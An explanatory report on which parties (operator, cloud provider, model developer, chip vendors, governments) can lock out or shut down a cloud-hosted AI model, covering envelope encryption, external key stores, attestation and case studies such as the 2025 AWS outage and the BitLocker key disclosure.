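# Who can lock out or shut down the operator of a cloud-hosted AI system: encryption keys, administrator rights and firmware updates

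## The parties and the powers they hold over a hosted AI system

A cloud-hosted AI system is an AI model that an organisation, known as the operator, runs on rented computers. The operator's staff or customers send requests to the model over a network. The operator typically owns neither the building nor the chips, and often did not make the model. Several other companies can therefore interfere with the system by technical or contractual means, and governments with authority over those companies can order them to do so.

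Interference takes two forms, lockout and shutdown. In a lockout, the operator loses the ability to use or administer the system, whether or not the system keeps running. In a shutdown, the system stops running, no matter who ordered it. The two often happen together, but a company whose administrators cannot sign in may still have a model answering its customers, with nobody able to correct it.

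### The path of a request

A hospital network, for example, uses a language model to summarise patient records. The hospital licenses the model from a developer and receives a copy of the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. It runs this copy on 100 rented servers, each with several accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. The cloud provider's storage holds the encrypted weights and the data key that decrypts them. The data key is itself encrypted with a second key, the wrapping key. The hospital keeps the wrapping key in its own building, in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them.

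Before a doctor can use the model, an administrator at the hospital must sign in to its account with the provider and request a machine. The request goes to the management plane, which consists of the accounts, interfaces and software the provider uses to create, configure, suspend and delete machines. After the management plane assigns a server, the server's firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system, starts the hardware. The server then fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and sends the data key to the hospital's HSM for decryption. It uses the decrypted key to decrypt the weights and copies them into the accelerators' memory. Finally, the server starts the model service, the program that receives requests.

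The doctor's request takes a much shorter route, over the network to the model service, which checks the doctor's credentials and passes the text, as numbers, to the accelerators. They process it using the weights already in memory, and the answer returns the same way. The request doesn't use the HSM or the stored copy of the weights, so somebody who controlled only the HSM could keep another server from starting but couldn't stop the hundred already running.

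### Five parties

The hospital is the operator and controls the software on the servers, its users' accounts and the wrapping key. It only rents the machines, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* says that under this arrangement the customer is responsible for the operating system, the network controls, the applications and the data, while the provider is responsible for the computers and the physical security of the data centre. Although the hospital is responsible for its operating system, the provider can switch off the computer it runs on.

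The cloud provider possesses the servers and runs the management plane, so every instruction the hospital gives about its machines passes through the provider's software.

The model developer's control depends on how it delivers the model. If the hospital sent its requests to a service that the developer ran, the developer could see them and could stop answering. It has much less control over a copy on the hospital's rented servers. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* makes a similar distinction about responsibility, which may rest with the developer of a hosted model but shift to a customer who deploys a copy. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, likens the developer to a car manufacturer. The comparison fits the hospital's case fairly well, because a manufacturer can't control a car it has sold unless it built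 in a remote control.

Hardware and firmware vendors make the processors, the accelerators and the low-level software inside them, and rarely deal with the hospital. They keep some influence after the sale because the chips accept only firmware with the right signature, and because the vendors can confirm, or decline to confirm, that a chip is genuine. One company can be both a cloud provider and a hardware vendor. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, fits its servers with its own security chip, which AWS (2026) says protects against unauthorised changes to firmware.

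Governments ordinarily have no account on the system and no key to it, so they act by giving orders to parties that do. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds on which a state may claim authority over a data centre. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate conduct on its own soil, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The home governments of the hospital, the provider, the developer and the chip makers may therefore all have a claim to authority over some part of the same system.

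### Reading, changing and stopping

These parties can hold four distinct powers: to read what the system contains, to change what it does, to lock out its operator and to shut it down. Security engineers more often speak of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Reading threatens confidentiality and changing threatens integrity. Lockout and shutdown both threaten availability, which may be one reason people treat them as the same thing.

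Encryption mainly affects who can read data. Google Cloud's *Confidential Computing* distinguishes three states of data that encryption can protect. Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as the hospital's weights on the provider's disks. Encryption in transit protects data moving between two points, such as the doctor's request. Encryption in use protects data during processing, which is harder because a processor ordinarily needs unencrypted data to compute. Without encryption in use, according to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the provider has unrestricted access to the memory of its customers' virtual machines (the software-defined computers it rents out), however strong the disk encryption. The hospital's HSM therefore keeps the provider from reading the weights in storage, but doesn't protect them once a server has loaded them.

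Processor makers have responded with the trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's own administrators. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) built an example close to the hospital's case for *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards agency NIST. Their example uses an encrypted model to analyse sample health data on a virtual machine rented from Microsoft. A key service releases the model's decryption key only after attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded.

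None of this keeps the machine running. The processor in that example uses Intel's TDX technology, and Intel excludes denial of service against the protected machine from its security aims because the provider's software controls all of that machine's resources. In its review of TDX 1.5, Google gives the same reason why availability is not a listed objective. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani et al., compares four commercial technologies of this kind and finds that all of them leave denial of service against the customer's machine out of scope. It is hard to see how any of them could prevent it, since a company that supplies the electricity can cut it.

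Providers' own commitments have the same gap. AWS states that none of its staff, whatever their privileges, can log in to the computers that host customers' machines or read those machines' memory, and that maintenance goes through a limited set of logged administrative interfaces. These commitments restrict access to customers' data but don't stop AWS from ending the service. Under the customer agreement last updated in June (AWS, 2026), AWS will not disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a "binding order" makes it necessary. But AWS may end the service immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". On the face of the contract, a government therefore needs less to have a customer cut off than to see its files.

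The power to change the system depends heavily on digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the procedure. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short digest, and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. For firmware, the message is the update file and the recipient is the chip.

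A valid signature shows that firmware was signed with the vendor's private key, but not that the firmware is safe, that it is the newest version or that the signer acted willingly. A vendor under a government order can produce a valid signature, and so can a thief who has the key. Signed firmware must still be installed, and in a rented data centre the provider usually does this. The provider cannot substitute its own firmware on a chip that accepts only the vendor's signature, so changing the firmware by the ordinary route takes both the vendor and the provider.

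### Refusing a start and halting a running system

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an outage in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025 made launches of new virtual machines fail, while those already running "remained healthy" throughout. Late on 19 October, a fault in automated software erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database that much of AWS's own infrastructure relies on. The system that manages the physical servers must check in with each one every few minutes to keep a lease on it, and it needs the database to do so. Servers without a lease could not take new virtual machines. Launches did not fully recover until 1:50 the next afternoon, about 14 hours after the fault.

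For about an hour and a half that night, some customers also could not sign in to the management console, but their machines kept running.

Some running systems did stop later. Amazon Redshift, a service for analysing large databases, runs on clusters of machines whose credentials expire. When the credentials expired, an automatic routine tried to replace the machines, but the new ones could not start and the clusters became unavailable. AWS finished restoring them more than 28 hours after the original fault.

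A refusal to start is thus often a slow shutdown, and its speed depends on how often the system has to renew something. If the hospital restarts each of its 100 servers once a week to install patches, a refusal lasting a week takes them all down, unless somebody notices in time and postpones the restarts, leaving the servers without the patches. If the hospital never restarts a server on purpose, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day, about half are still running after 69 days (100 × 0.99<sup>69</sup> ≈ 50).

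### Who holds what in the hospital's case

The table assumes that the servers load the weights into ordinary memory, without a trusted execution environment.

| Party | Read | Change | Lock out | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (operator) | Its own data, and the weights as far as the licence allows | Its software and settings, but not the firmware | Its own users and staff | Can halt servers through the management plane, and block new starts by withholding the wrapping key |
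| Cloud provider | Not the stored weights; possibly the memory of running servers, depending on the provider's design | Host software and network; installs firmware | Can suspend the hospital's account | Can halt all 100 servers and refuse new starts |
| Model developer | Nothing by default | Only through new versions that the hospital installs | Only if the software depends on a licence check | Only if the software depends on a licence check |
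| Hardware and firmware vendors | Nothing by default, though flawed or hostile firmware could open a way | Firmware, once somebody installs the signed update | No direct means | No direct means; a disabling update would still need someone to install it |
| Governments | Whatever a party under their authority can read | Whatever that party can change | By order to the provider, or to a developer with a licence check | By order to any party that can do it |

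The hospital's HSM lets it block a new server from starting, but not start one on its own. A new server needs both the provider's machine and the hospital's key, so either party can prevent a start. A server that is already running keeps running unless the provider interferes with it.

### Ownership, data location and operational control

An organisation can lose the use of its data and software even if it owns the data and has paid for the software. This happened in July 2025 to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13 percent. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to the refiner in India. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that Nayara sued in Delhi, complaining that Microsoft was restricting access to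 "its own data" despite fully paid-up licences. Nobody disputed who owned the data, but employees could not reach their email or the company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Microsoft restored the services before the court ruled, so the court did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them. The services were office software, not AI, but the hospital would be in much the same position.

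The standard AWS contract also separates ownership of content from access to it. AWS obtains no rights to a customer's content beyond those it needs to provide the service, and the customer chooses the region where the content is stored. But AWS may suspend the account immediately on notice if, for instance, it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. If AWS ends the contract for its own convenience, a customer that has paid its bills has 30 days afterwards to retrieve its content, but this does not apply if AWS ends the contract to satisfy a government. A hospital network might negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

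In *Ownership, Control and Possession*, written for a company that sells key-management products, Beveridge (2022) observes that a customer using a provider's standard key service owns the key and shares control of it, but the provider possesses it. The hospital keeps possession of its wrapping key by storing it in its own HSM, but it cannot hold the servers itself.

Data kept in the country may still be stored in a data centre run by a foreign company. Richardson and colleagues collected public records of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent. These figures are rough because the records named no operating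 company for projects worth 36 percent of total investment. Excluding those projects raises the American share from 48 percent to about three quarters. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give control of it, because control also depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers the formal matters of jurisdiction, compliance and ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe a system, decide what it should do and make that happen. The European Commission's purchasing rules for cloud services make a similar separation. Under its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, evaluators assess a provider separately under eight headings, including ownership, legal exposure, data handling,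 operations and supply chain. The provider's overall assurance level is the lowest it reaches under any heading, so a provider with European owners and data centres can still be rated low if its operations are under foreign control.

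## Withdrawing a storage key and what it stops

The hospital can refuse to let its servers decrypt the stored weights, though it cannot take the servers away from the cloud provider. The effect depends on who holds the wrapping key and what the servers have already decrypted.

### Envelope encryption

Cloud storage services usually encrypt data in two layers, a method known as envelope encryption. Let W be the weights, D the data key and K the wrapping key, and let Enc(key, data) stand for the result of encrypting some data with a key. The provider's storage then holds two items:

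- the encrypted weights, Enc(D, W)
- the encrypted data key, Enc(K, D)

The device that holds K decrypts only the data key, so it handles very little data. A 256-bit data key is 32 bytes, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This makes it practical to keep K in an HSM, even a distant one, and to replace K without re-encrypting the weights. When a customer changes K on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the storage service re-encrypts only the data keys, and Microsoft says running virtual machines are unaffected.

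Destroying K is more drastic than refusing its use. Once the last decrypted copy of D is also gone, nobody can read the stored weights again. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. For an ordinary licensed model, this may be only a nuisance, because the developer can supply another copy. But the developer can't replace the hospital's patient records or any version of the model that the hospital has trained further on its own data.

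### Who holds the wrapping key

By default, the provider creates and manages the storage key. Customers cannot disable such keys, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*, so a hospital that accepted the default could not withdraw the key to the model's encrypted weights.

A customer-managed key is stored in the provider's hardware security modules, but the customer decides who may use it and can disable, re-enable or delete it. AWS recommends disabling a key before deleting it, since deletion is irreversible. The customer's decisions take effect only if the provider's software carries them out, and a provider that suspends the customer's account can also deny it the use of the key.

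Microsoft sells a stricter version called Managed HSM, which gives each customer a dedicated cluster of devices. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, the company's staff cannot read the keys, and cannot restore the cluster without secrets that the customer generates and protects with a quorum of its own people. Microsoft still houses the devices, so it could make the keys unavailable even though it cannot read them.

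The customer can also generate K in its own HSM and import a copy into the provider's HSM ("bring your own key"). AWS lets customers delete the imported copy on demand or set an expiry date for it. If the hospital imported K with a 24-hour expiry and renewed it daily, AWS's copy would expire within a day of the hospital losing its account, without anyone sending a command. Until then, AWS's HSMs would still have a working copy.

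With an external key store, or "hold your own key", the storage key never enters the provider's hardware security modules. The provider has to send a request to the customer's device for each operation that uses the key.

The table shows how these powers fall in AWS's versions of the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can use K | Who can refuse its use | Who can delete it | Who can recover it |
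|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | AWS's services, for the customer | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Customer-managed key in AWS's HSM | AWS's HSM, for users the customer authorises | The customer, by disabling it; AWS, by suspending service | The customer, after a waiting period | The customer, by cancelling the deletion in time; afterwards nobody |
| Imported key | The same, while AWS has the copy | The customer, by deleting the copy or letting it expire; AWS, by suspending service | The customer can delete AWS's copy at once | The customer, by importing its own copy again |
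| External key store | The customer's device, when AWS sends a request | The customer or AWS | The customer; AWS has no access to K | The customer, from its own backups |

A provider can also stop offering one of these arrangements. Google used to let customers encrypt virtual disks with keys they supplied themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Deprecation of customer-supplied encryption keys (CSEK) in Compute Engine*, customers have been unable to encrypt disks or disk images this way since 20 July 2026, and Google will remove the feature completely a year after that date. Google directs customers to keys managed in its own key service instead.

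### Amazon's external key store

AWS's *External key stores* sets out the procedure in detail. It involves AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), the customer's HSM and a proxy, which is a program that the customer runs to pass requests between the two. KMS also has a key of its own for each external key, here called A. When the hospital saves its weights, the following happens:

1. The storage service asks KMS for a data key.
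2. KMS generates D and encrypts it with its own key, giving Enc(A, D).
3. KMS signs a request and sends it to the hospital's proxy with Enc(A, D) and the identifier of K. It does not send D itself.
4. The proxy checks that the request came from KMS. It can also apply the hospital's own rules about who may use the key and when.
5. The HSM encrypts what it has received, giving Enc(K, Enc(A, D)), and returns this through the proxy.
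6. KMS passes D and the double-encrypted copy to the storage service.
7. The storage service encrypts the weights with D, destroys D and stores the double-encrypted copy beside the weights.

To read the weights later, the storage service sends the double-encrypted copy of D back to KMS, which forwards it to the proxy. The HSM removes the outer layer with K, and KMS removes the inner one with A. Either AWS or the hospital can block decryption. AWS cannot remove the outer layer without the hospital. The hospital can remove that layer alone, but only KMS can decrypt the remaining Enc(A, D).

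The hospital's veto does not fully protect its data from being read, because KMS generates D in the second step and the storage service uses D unencrypted in the last one. The hospital therefore relies on AWS's software to destroy D afterwards. Requests to the proxy identify which AWS user or service asked for the key, but the hospital would need attestation to establish what software the server was running.

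AWS's veto matters more for lockout. A customer cannot decrypt its data outside AWS even if it has the external key, and it cannot recreate the corresponding KMS key if somebody deletes it. A hospital that lost its AWS account could therefore not read its encrypted files, even if it held K and a full copy of them. To guard against this, it would need a separate copy of the weights and records outside AWS, encrypted with a key that does not depend on AWS.

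The hospital can withdraw its keys in three ways. It can disable a single key in KMS almost immediately. It can disconnect the whole key store, which takes about five minutes and makes every key in the store unavailable until the hospital reconnects it, according to AWS's *Disconnect an external key store*. Both commands go through the hospital's AWS account. The hospital can also turn off the proxy, which AWS described when it launched the service as "effectively a kill switch you control". That needs no AWS account if the proxy runs in the hospital's building, but AWS also allows customers to host the proxy on its cloud, which would put the kill switch back on the provider's machines.

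### Azure's and Google's services

Google's Cloud External Key Manager also uses two layers, with one key in Google's key service and the other in the customer's key manager. Google Cloud says decryption requires both. External Key Manager covers many Google products, including Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models.

Google offers an option called Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to each request sent to the customer's key manager. The customer can set the key manager to refuse requests with particular codes. This gives the customer finer control than allowing or refusing all requests, but the customer has to trust Google to state the reason correctly.

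Some customers let Google's key service manage their external keys, so that they can create and destroy keys in one place. When a customer destroys a key there, Google waits for a set period, then destroys its own half of the key and sends the external key manager a request to destroy the other half. The data becomes unreadable as soon as Google's half is destroyed, even if the external half survives. Google cannot send such requests to the key manager without the customer's permission.

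A customer can also have a partner company run the key manager. The customer then doesn't have to operate hardware security modules (HSMs), but one more company can refuse to provide the key or lose it.

Microsoft opened Azure's newer equivalent as a public preview in July 2026, a year after promising it, and customers have to ask their Microsoft account team for access. Managed HSM forwards requests to a device that the customer or a partner runs outside Microsoft's data centres, and the customer can disconnect the device at any time. The preview covers only data at rest. Microsoft's availability guarantee ends where Azure calls the customer's equipment.

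### How long a running server lasts

Suppose the hospital stores its weights on AWS volumes, the virtual disks that AWS attaches to rented machines. AWS generates a separate data key for each volume, so 100 servers with a volume each would have 100 data keys, all encrypted under K. When AWS attaches a volume, it decrypts that volume's data key and loads it into Nitro, the hardware in its servers that encrypts and decrypts all the data passing to and from the volume.

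If the hospital then disables K, the servers keep running. The data key "persists in the Nitro hardware" while the volume stays attached, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. AWS removes the data key when the volume is detached, and the next attempt to attach the volume fails.

The delay can be long. Suppose each server restarts at random, on average once every 30 days, and that every restart detaches the volume. The expected share of servers that have lost access t days after the hospital disables K is

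1 − e<sup>−t/30</sup>

About 3 of the 100 servers would have stopped after one day, 21 after a week and 63 after 30 days. The last server would take about 156 days on average. Restarts that leave the volume attached would not stop a server, so the real counts could be lower. Detaching the volumes by hand would not necessarily stop the model, since the weights are already in the accelerators' memory. To halt the model promptly, the hospital has to stop the machines.

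Weights in Amazon S3, a file storage service, would become inaccessible sooner. With one common cost-saving setting, S3 keeps data keys for a few minutes before it needs K again. After that, a server that fetches its weights from S3 would be unable to load them the next time it started.

Azure, by contrast, automatically shuts down any running virtual machine whose system or data disks use a key that the customer has disabled, deleted or let expire. Disk reads and writes generally begin to fail an hour after the key is withdrawn. The machines will not start again until the customer enables the key or assigns a new one.

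Google lets customers choose whether revoking a key stops their virtual machines. The default is "NONE", so revocation doesn't shut the machines down unless the customer has changed the setting. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run V2 API* lists two revocation settings for Cloud Run, a Google service that runs programs without customers having to manage servers. One prevents new instances of the program from starting, and the other also shuts down existing instances.

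Atlassian, an online office-software company, gives its customers a similar power over its hosted products. If a customer revokes the key, Atlassian typically suspends the customer's sites within 30 minutes to an hour, and the customer may lose up to an hour of data from before the revocation.

These automatic shutdowns are convenient, but they depend on the provider's software to detect that the key has gone and stop the machine. If the hospital trusts the provider to do this, it could send an ordinary stop command instead, which would work faster. A hospital that doesn't trust the provider can't rely on the automatic shutdown either. The hospital's own HSM can only refuse to decrypt a data key that the provider no longer has.

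The hospital could shorten the delay by writing its model service to request the key every ten minutes and shut down if the request is refused. But then a fault in the hospital's HSM that lasted more than ten minutes would take the whole system down. A provider determined to keep the model running might also alter the program, unless something else protected the program.

### Copies that the customer's key does not cover

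A customer's key protects only the storage to which the customer or the provider has applied it. For example, an Azure virtual machine can have a temporary disk on the physical server as well as permanent disks. If the customer turns on encryption for the whole host, Azure encrypts the temporary disk with a key that Microsoft manages, even if the customer manages the key for the permanent disks. Azure encrypts disk caches with whichever type of key the customer chose for the disks being cached.

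Engineers often copy AI weights to a fast local disk so that the model loads quickly. If the hospital did this on Azure and then disabled its key, a copy of the weights could remain on the server, encrypted with Microsoft's key. Azure would shut the machine down if the hospital's key encrypted its permanent disks, but disabling the key would not trigger a shutdown if it encrypted only the separate store of weights.

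Managed AI services give the customer less control over encryption because the provider sets up the machines. In Azure's AI services, a customer can apply its own key to stored data, but Microsoft does not support customer-managed keys for the system and temporary disks of the machines it provides for tasks such as fine-tuning a model. The machines in its serverless option, which Microsoft creates for a job and then removes, also use Microsoft's keys for their system disks. A key set on the main AI resource does not cover the storage accounts and other services that the resource depends on, so the customer must set the key on each one.

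Because of such leftovers, a customer who disables a key cannot assume that every copy of its data has become unreadable. The leftovers may be short-lived, and they do not mean that Microsoft's staff can read the disks at will.

Azure also makes it harder to destroy a key quickly. Before a customer can use its own key with the AI services, it must turn on soft delete, which keeps deleted keys recoverable for a time, and purge protection, which prevents anyone from erasing them early. These settings protect the hospital from a careless or malicious administrator. They also stop it from crypto-shredding its data in an emergency, although it can still disable the key.

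If the hospital uses a hosted model instead of its own copy, withdrawing its key may not affect the model. The hospital's key would cover the prompts, files and training data it stored with the service, while the keys of whoever ran the model would cover the weights. Withdrawing the key might make the service useless to the hospital, but it would not affect other customers.

### Lost keys and outages

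Customers that keep a key so they can withhold it from the cloud provider also risk losing it. Google and AWS both warn that they cannot recover a customer's data if the customer loses an external key. A hospital that kept its key in one hardware security module (HSM), with no backup, could lose its records in a fire. Each backup reduces that risk but creates another copy that somebody might steal or a court might seize.

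Outages are more common than permanent losses. AWS customers whose HSM or proxy is unavailable cannot start virtual machines that depend on the external key, store or retrieve files protected by it, or connect to databases that use it. A slow reply can have the same effect as no reply. AWS says trouble usually starts at 250 milliseconds. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* says Google's services abandon a request after 150 milliseconds. AWS recommends a network round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds, which a key device on another continent would often exceed.

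Google advises customers to run at least two replicas of their key service, with at least three machines in each and independent power supplies, and to keep backups of the keys in several places. Even then, a network connection that works 99.9 percent of the time may be down for almost nine hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). The hospital's running servers would probably keep working through such an interruption, but the hospital could not replace any that failed during it. A patient database that fetched keys more often would be affected sooner.

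Google treats a revoked key differently from an unreachable external key manager, at least for Cloud Run. According to Google Cloud's *Using customer managed encryption keys*, revoking a key prevents new instances from starting, but Google does not shut down running instances merely because it cannot reach the key manager, if it can retry the request.

Customers can also stop their own machines by accident. Azure treats an expired key like a disabled one, so a hospital that forgot an expiry date could have its servers shut down. Moving a subscription from one Microsoft directory to another can have a similar result, because the identity that gives the disks access to the key does not move with it.

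AWS advises most customers not to use external keys because the added risks to availability and speed "will, for most customers, exceed the perceived security benefits". One of its product managers described using them as "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS recommends them only where a regulation or similar obligation requires them, and then only for the most critical data. Microsoft gives much the same advice about its preview.

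AWS and Microsoft both have an interest in keeping customers on their own key services, though their prices barely reflect this. AWS charges a dollar a month per key wherever the customer stores it, and Microsoft adds no surcharge for external keys. The advice to use the providers' key services is probably sound for a customer mainly worried about accidents, because AWS is likely to run HSMs more reliably than a hospital would. It is less persuasive for a customer mainly worried about AWS itself, or about the government that can give AWS orders. Although AWS would still have a veto of its own, such a customer may reasonably accept a few hours of outage a year in return for having one too.

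### The BitLocker keys

In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three encrypted laptops. The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. A BitLocker recovery key opens the disk when the usual method fails, and Microsoft encourages users to back it up to the company's cloud in case they forget their password.

The FBI had seized the laptops while investigating fraud against a pandemic unemployment scheme in Guam. It served Microsoft with a search warrant, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* reports that court records show Microsoft complied on 10 February 2025. This was the first known case of its kind, although Microsoft said it receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year.

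The keys evidently worked, since O'Connor reported in *Guam PUA fraud case* that by 30 January 2026 the government had finished reviewing data extracted from the three drives and had begun giving copies to the defendants' lawyers. Investigators might not have unlocked the drives without Microsoft's help. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*, a forensic expert at ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, stated in a 2025 court document that ICE had no tools for breaking into devices encrypted with BitLocker.

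Microsoft also said it cannot comply with a request if the user never backed up the key to its cloud. The warrant succeeded because Microsoft had a copy. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that anyone who broke into Microsoft's cloud or forged a convincing police request could get the same copies.

The case concerned laptops, whereas cloud providers generally keep wrapping keys in HSMs, so a provider might be unable to hand over K the way Microsoft handed over the recovery keys. But a government doesn't need K if the provider can use it to decrypt the data and hand that over, and the US CLOUD Act extends such demands to data that American providers store abroad. With an external key store, a provider that had no decrypted copy of D would have to send a request to the hospital's proxy, where the hospital could see it and refuse.

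The FBI wanted to read the disks. If a government instead wanted to lock the hospital out, holding K externally would give the hospital little protection. The government could order AWS or Google to stop using the provider's half of the double encryption, and the hospital could not open the files with its own half alone.

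## Releasing keys only to approved hardware and software

With an external key store, the hospital can refuse to decrypt the data key, but once it agrees, it has to trust the provider's software with the decrypted key. A trusted execution environment allows a stricter rule, under which the key service releases the data key only after a machine has identified its hardware and software. The provider's administrators cannot read the memory that receives the key. This protects the weights much better against copying, but whoever writes the rule and whoever checks it both gain a way to keep the system from starting.

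### Protected memory on processors and accelerators

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and ran only specially written programs, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The usual form in the cloud today is the confidential virtual machine, which runs ordinary software. The processor encrypts all of the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never obtains. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

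Purely mathematical methods would need no special hardware, but they are not yet practical for this purpose. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is too immature for AI at the necessary scale and speed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer, but MIRI estimates that they slow computation by several orders of magnitude.

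Protecting the processor alone would leave the weights exposed, because the accelerators do most of the computation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, extends the protection to its chips. The software in the confidential machine and the firmware in the accelerator establish a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. The accelerator also disables its debugging connection and blocks the server's remote-management controller from reaching customer data.

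Large models run on several accelerators that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA's Hopper generation does not encrypt this traffic. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it for up to eight accelerators in one virtual machine, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack.

### From start-up to the first answer

Suppose the hospital rents servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. The procedure below combines NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* with the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

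1. The cloud provider launches a confidential virtual machine from an image, a file containing its operating system and programs. As the machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads, known as measurements. The accelerator separately checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware and will not run any other.
2. A service called the verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The machine replies with an attestation report containing the nonce, the measurements and a new public key, E. The processor and the accelerator sign their own parts of the evidence. Because of the nonce, nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
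3. The verifier traces the signatures back to certificates from Intel and NVIDIA and checks that the certificates are still valid. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved firmware and software should produce.
4. The machine sends the encrypted data key, Enc(K, D), to the key service. If the verifier's result satisfies the release policy, the key service decrypts D and returns it as Enc(E, D). Only the machine has the private key that matches E, so the provider's network carries the message without revealing D.
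5. The machine decrypts D, uses it to decrypt the weights inside protected memory, and begins accepting requests.

Ordinary maintenance can interrupt this sequence. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* warns that a firmware or driver update changes the evidence, so somebody has to update the reference values before the key service releases production keys. If the provider installed new firmware overnight without telling the hospital, the hospital might not be able to replace a failed server in the morning.

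The key service plays no part after the fourth step. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting the memory disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets. Each restart therefore begins at the first step and needs everybody's agreement again.

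### The policy, the verifier and the certificates

Several organisations make the decisions behind these five steps.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How it can prevent a start |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to launch the machine, and with which firmware | Cloud provider, choosing among versions the chip makers have signed | Refusing to launch, or installing a version the policy does not accept |
| What software the image contains | Model developer or hospital | Changing the image without updating the reference values |
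| Which chips are genuine | Intel and NVIDIA, through their certificates | Withdrawing a certificate |
| Which measurements are acceptable | NVIDIA for its firmware and drivers; whoever approves the image for the rest | Withholding a reference value or letting it go out of date |
| Whether the report passes | NVIDIA, Intel or the key's owner, depending on who runs the verifier | Rejecting the report or being offline |
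| Who gets the data key | Whoever controls the release policy | Changing the policy or disabling the key |

Controlling the release policy matters more than holding the device that stores the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps its wrapping key in AWS's own key service. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, add a line to the policy that grants the attacker access, and decrypt them. The attacker needs no attestation report, having changed the rule that required one. For the same reason, a hospital that keeps K in its own building gains little if the developer can edit the policy remotely.

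They suggest moving the key service to a machine the key's owner controls, which prevents this kind of attack through the cloud account. The owner must then build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are difficult. For particularly dangerous models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A thief would have fewer chances to use the service, but nobody could start a server without first arranging to bring it online.

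NVIDIA has a strong position in verification. It publishes its reference values and runs a cloud service that compares an accelerator's evidence with them and returns a signed pass or fail. It also runs the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Terms that NVIDIA (2026) last modified on 4 September require a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing.

Customers can run the check themselves, but they still depend partly on NVIDIA. Intel sells a verification service with a local verifier that can check NVIDIA evidence, but the verifier relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, software that stores copies of this data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost for systems with no outside connection and for strict data-sovereignty requirements, and says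 access requires an agreement with the company.

A stored copy lets the hospital keep running during an outage at NVIDIA, and probably for some time after a refusal. But the hospital would also find out later if NVIDIA withdrew a certificate because somebody had stolen the key behind it. The hospital could ignore such withdrawals, but it would still need NVIDIA's certificates, since nothing else distinguishes a genuine NVIDIA chip from an imitation.

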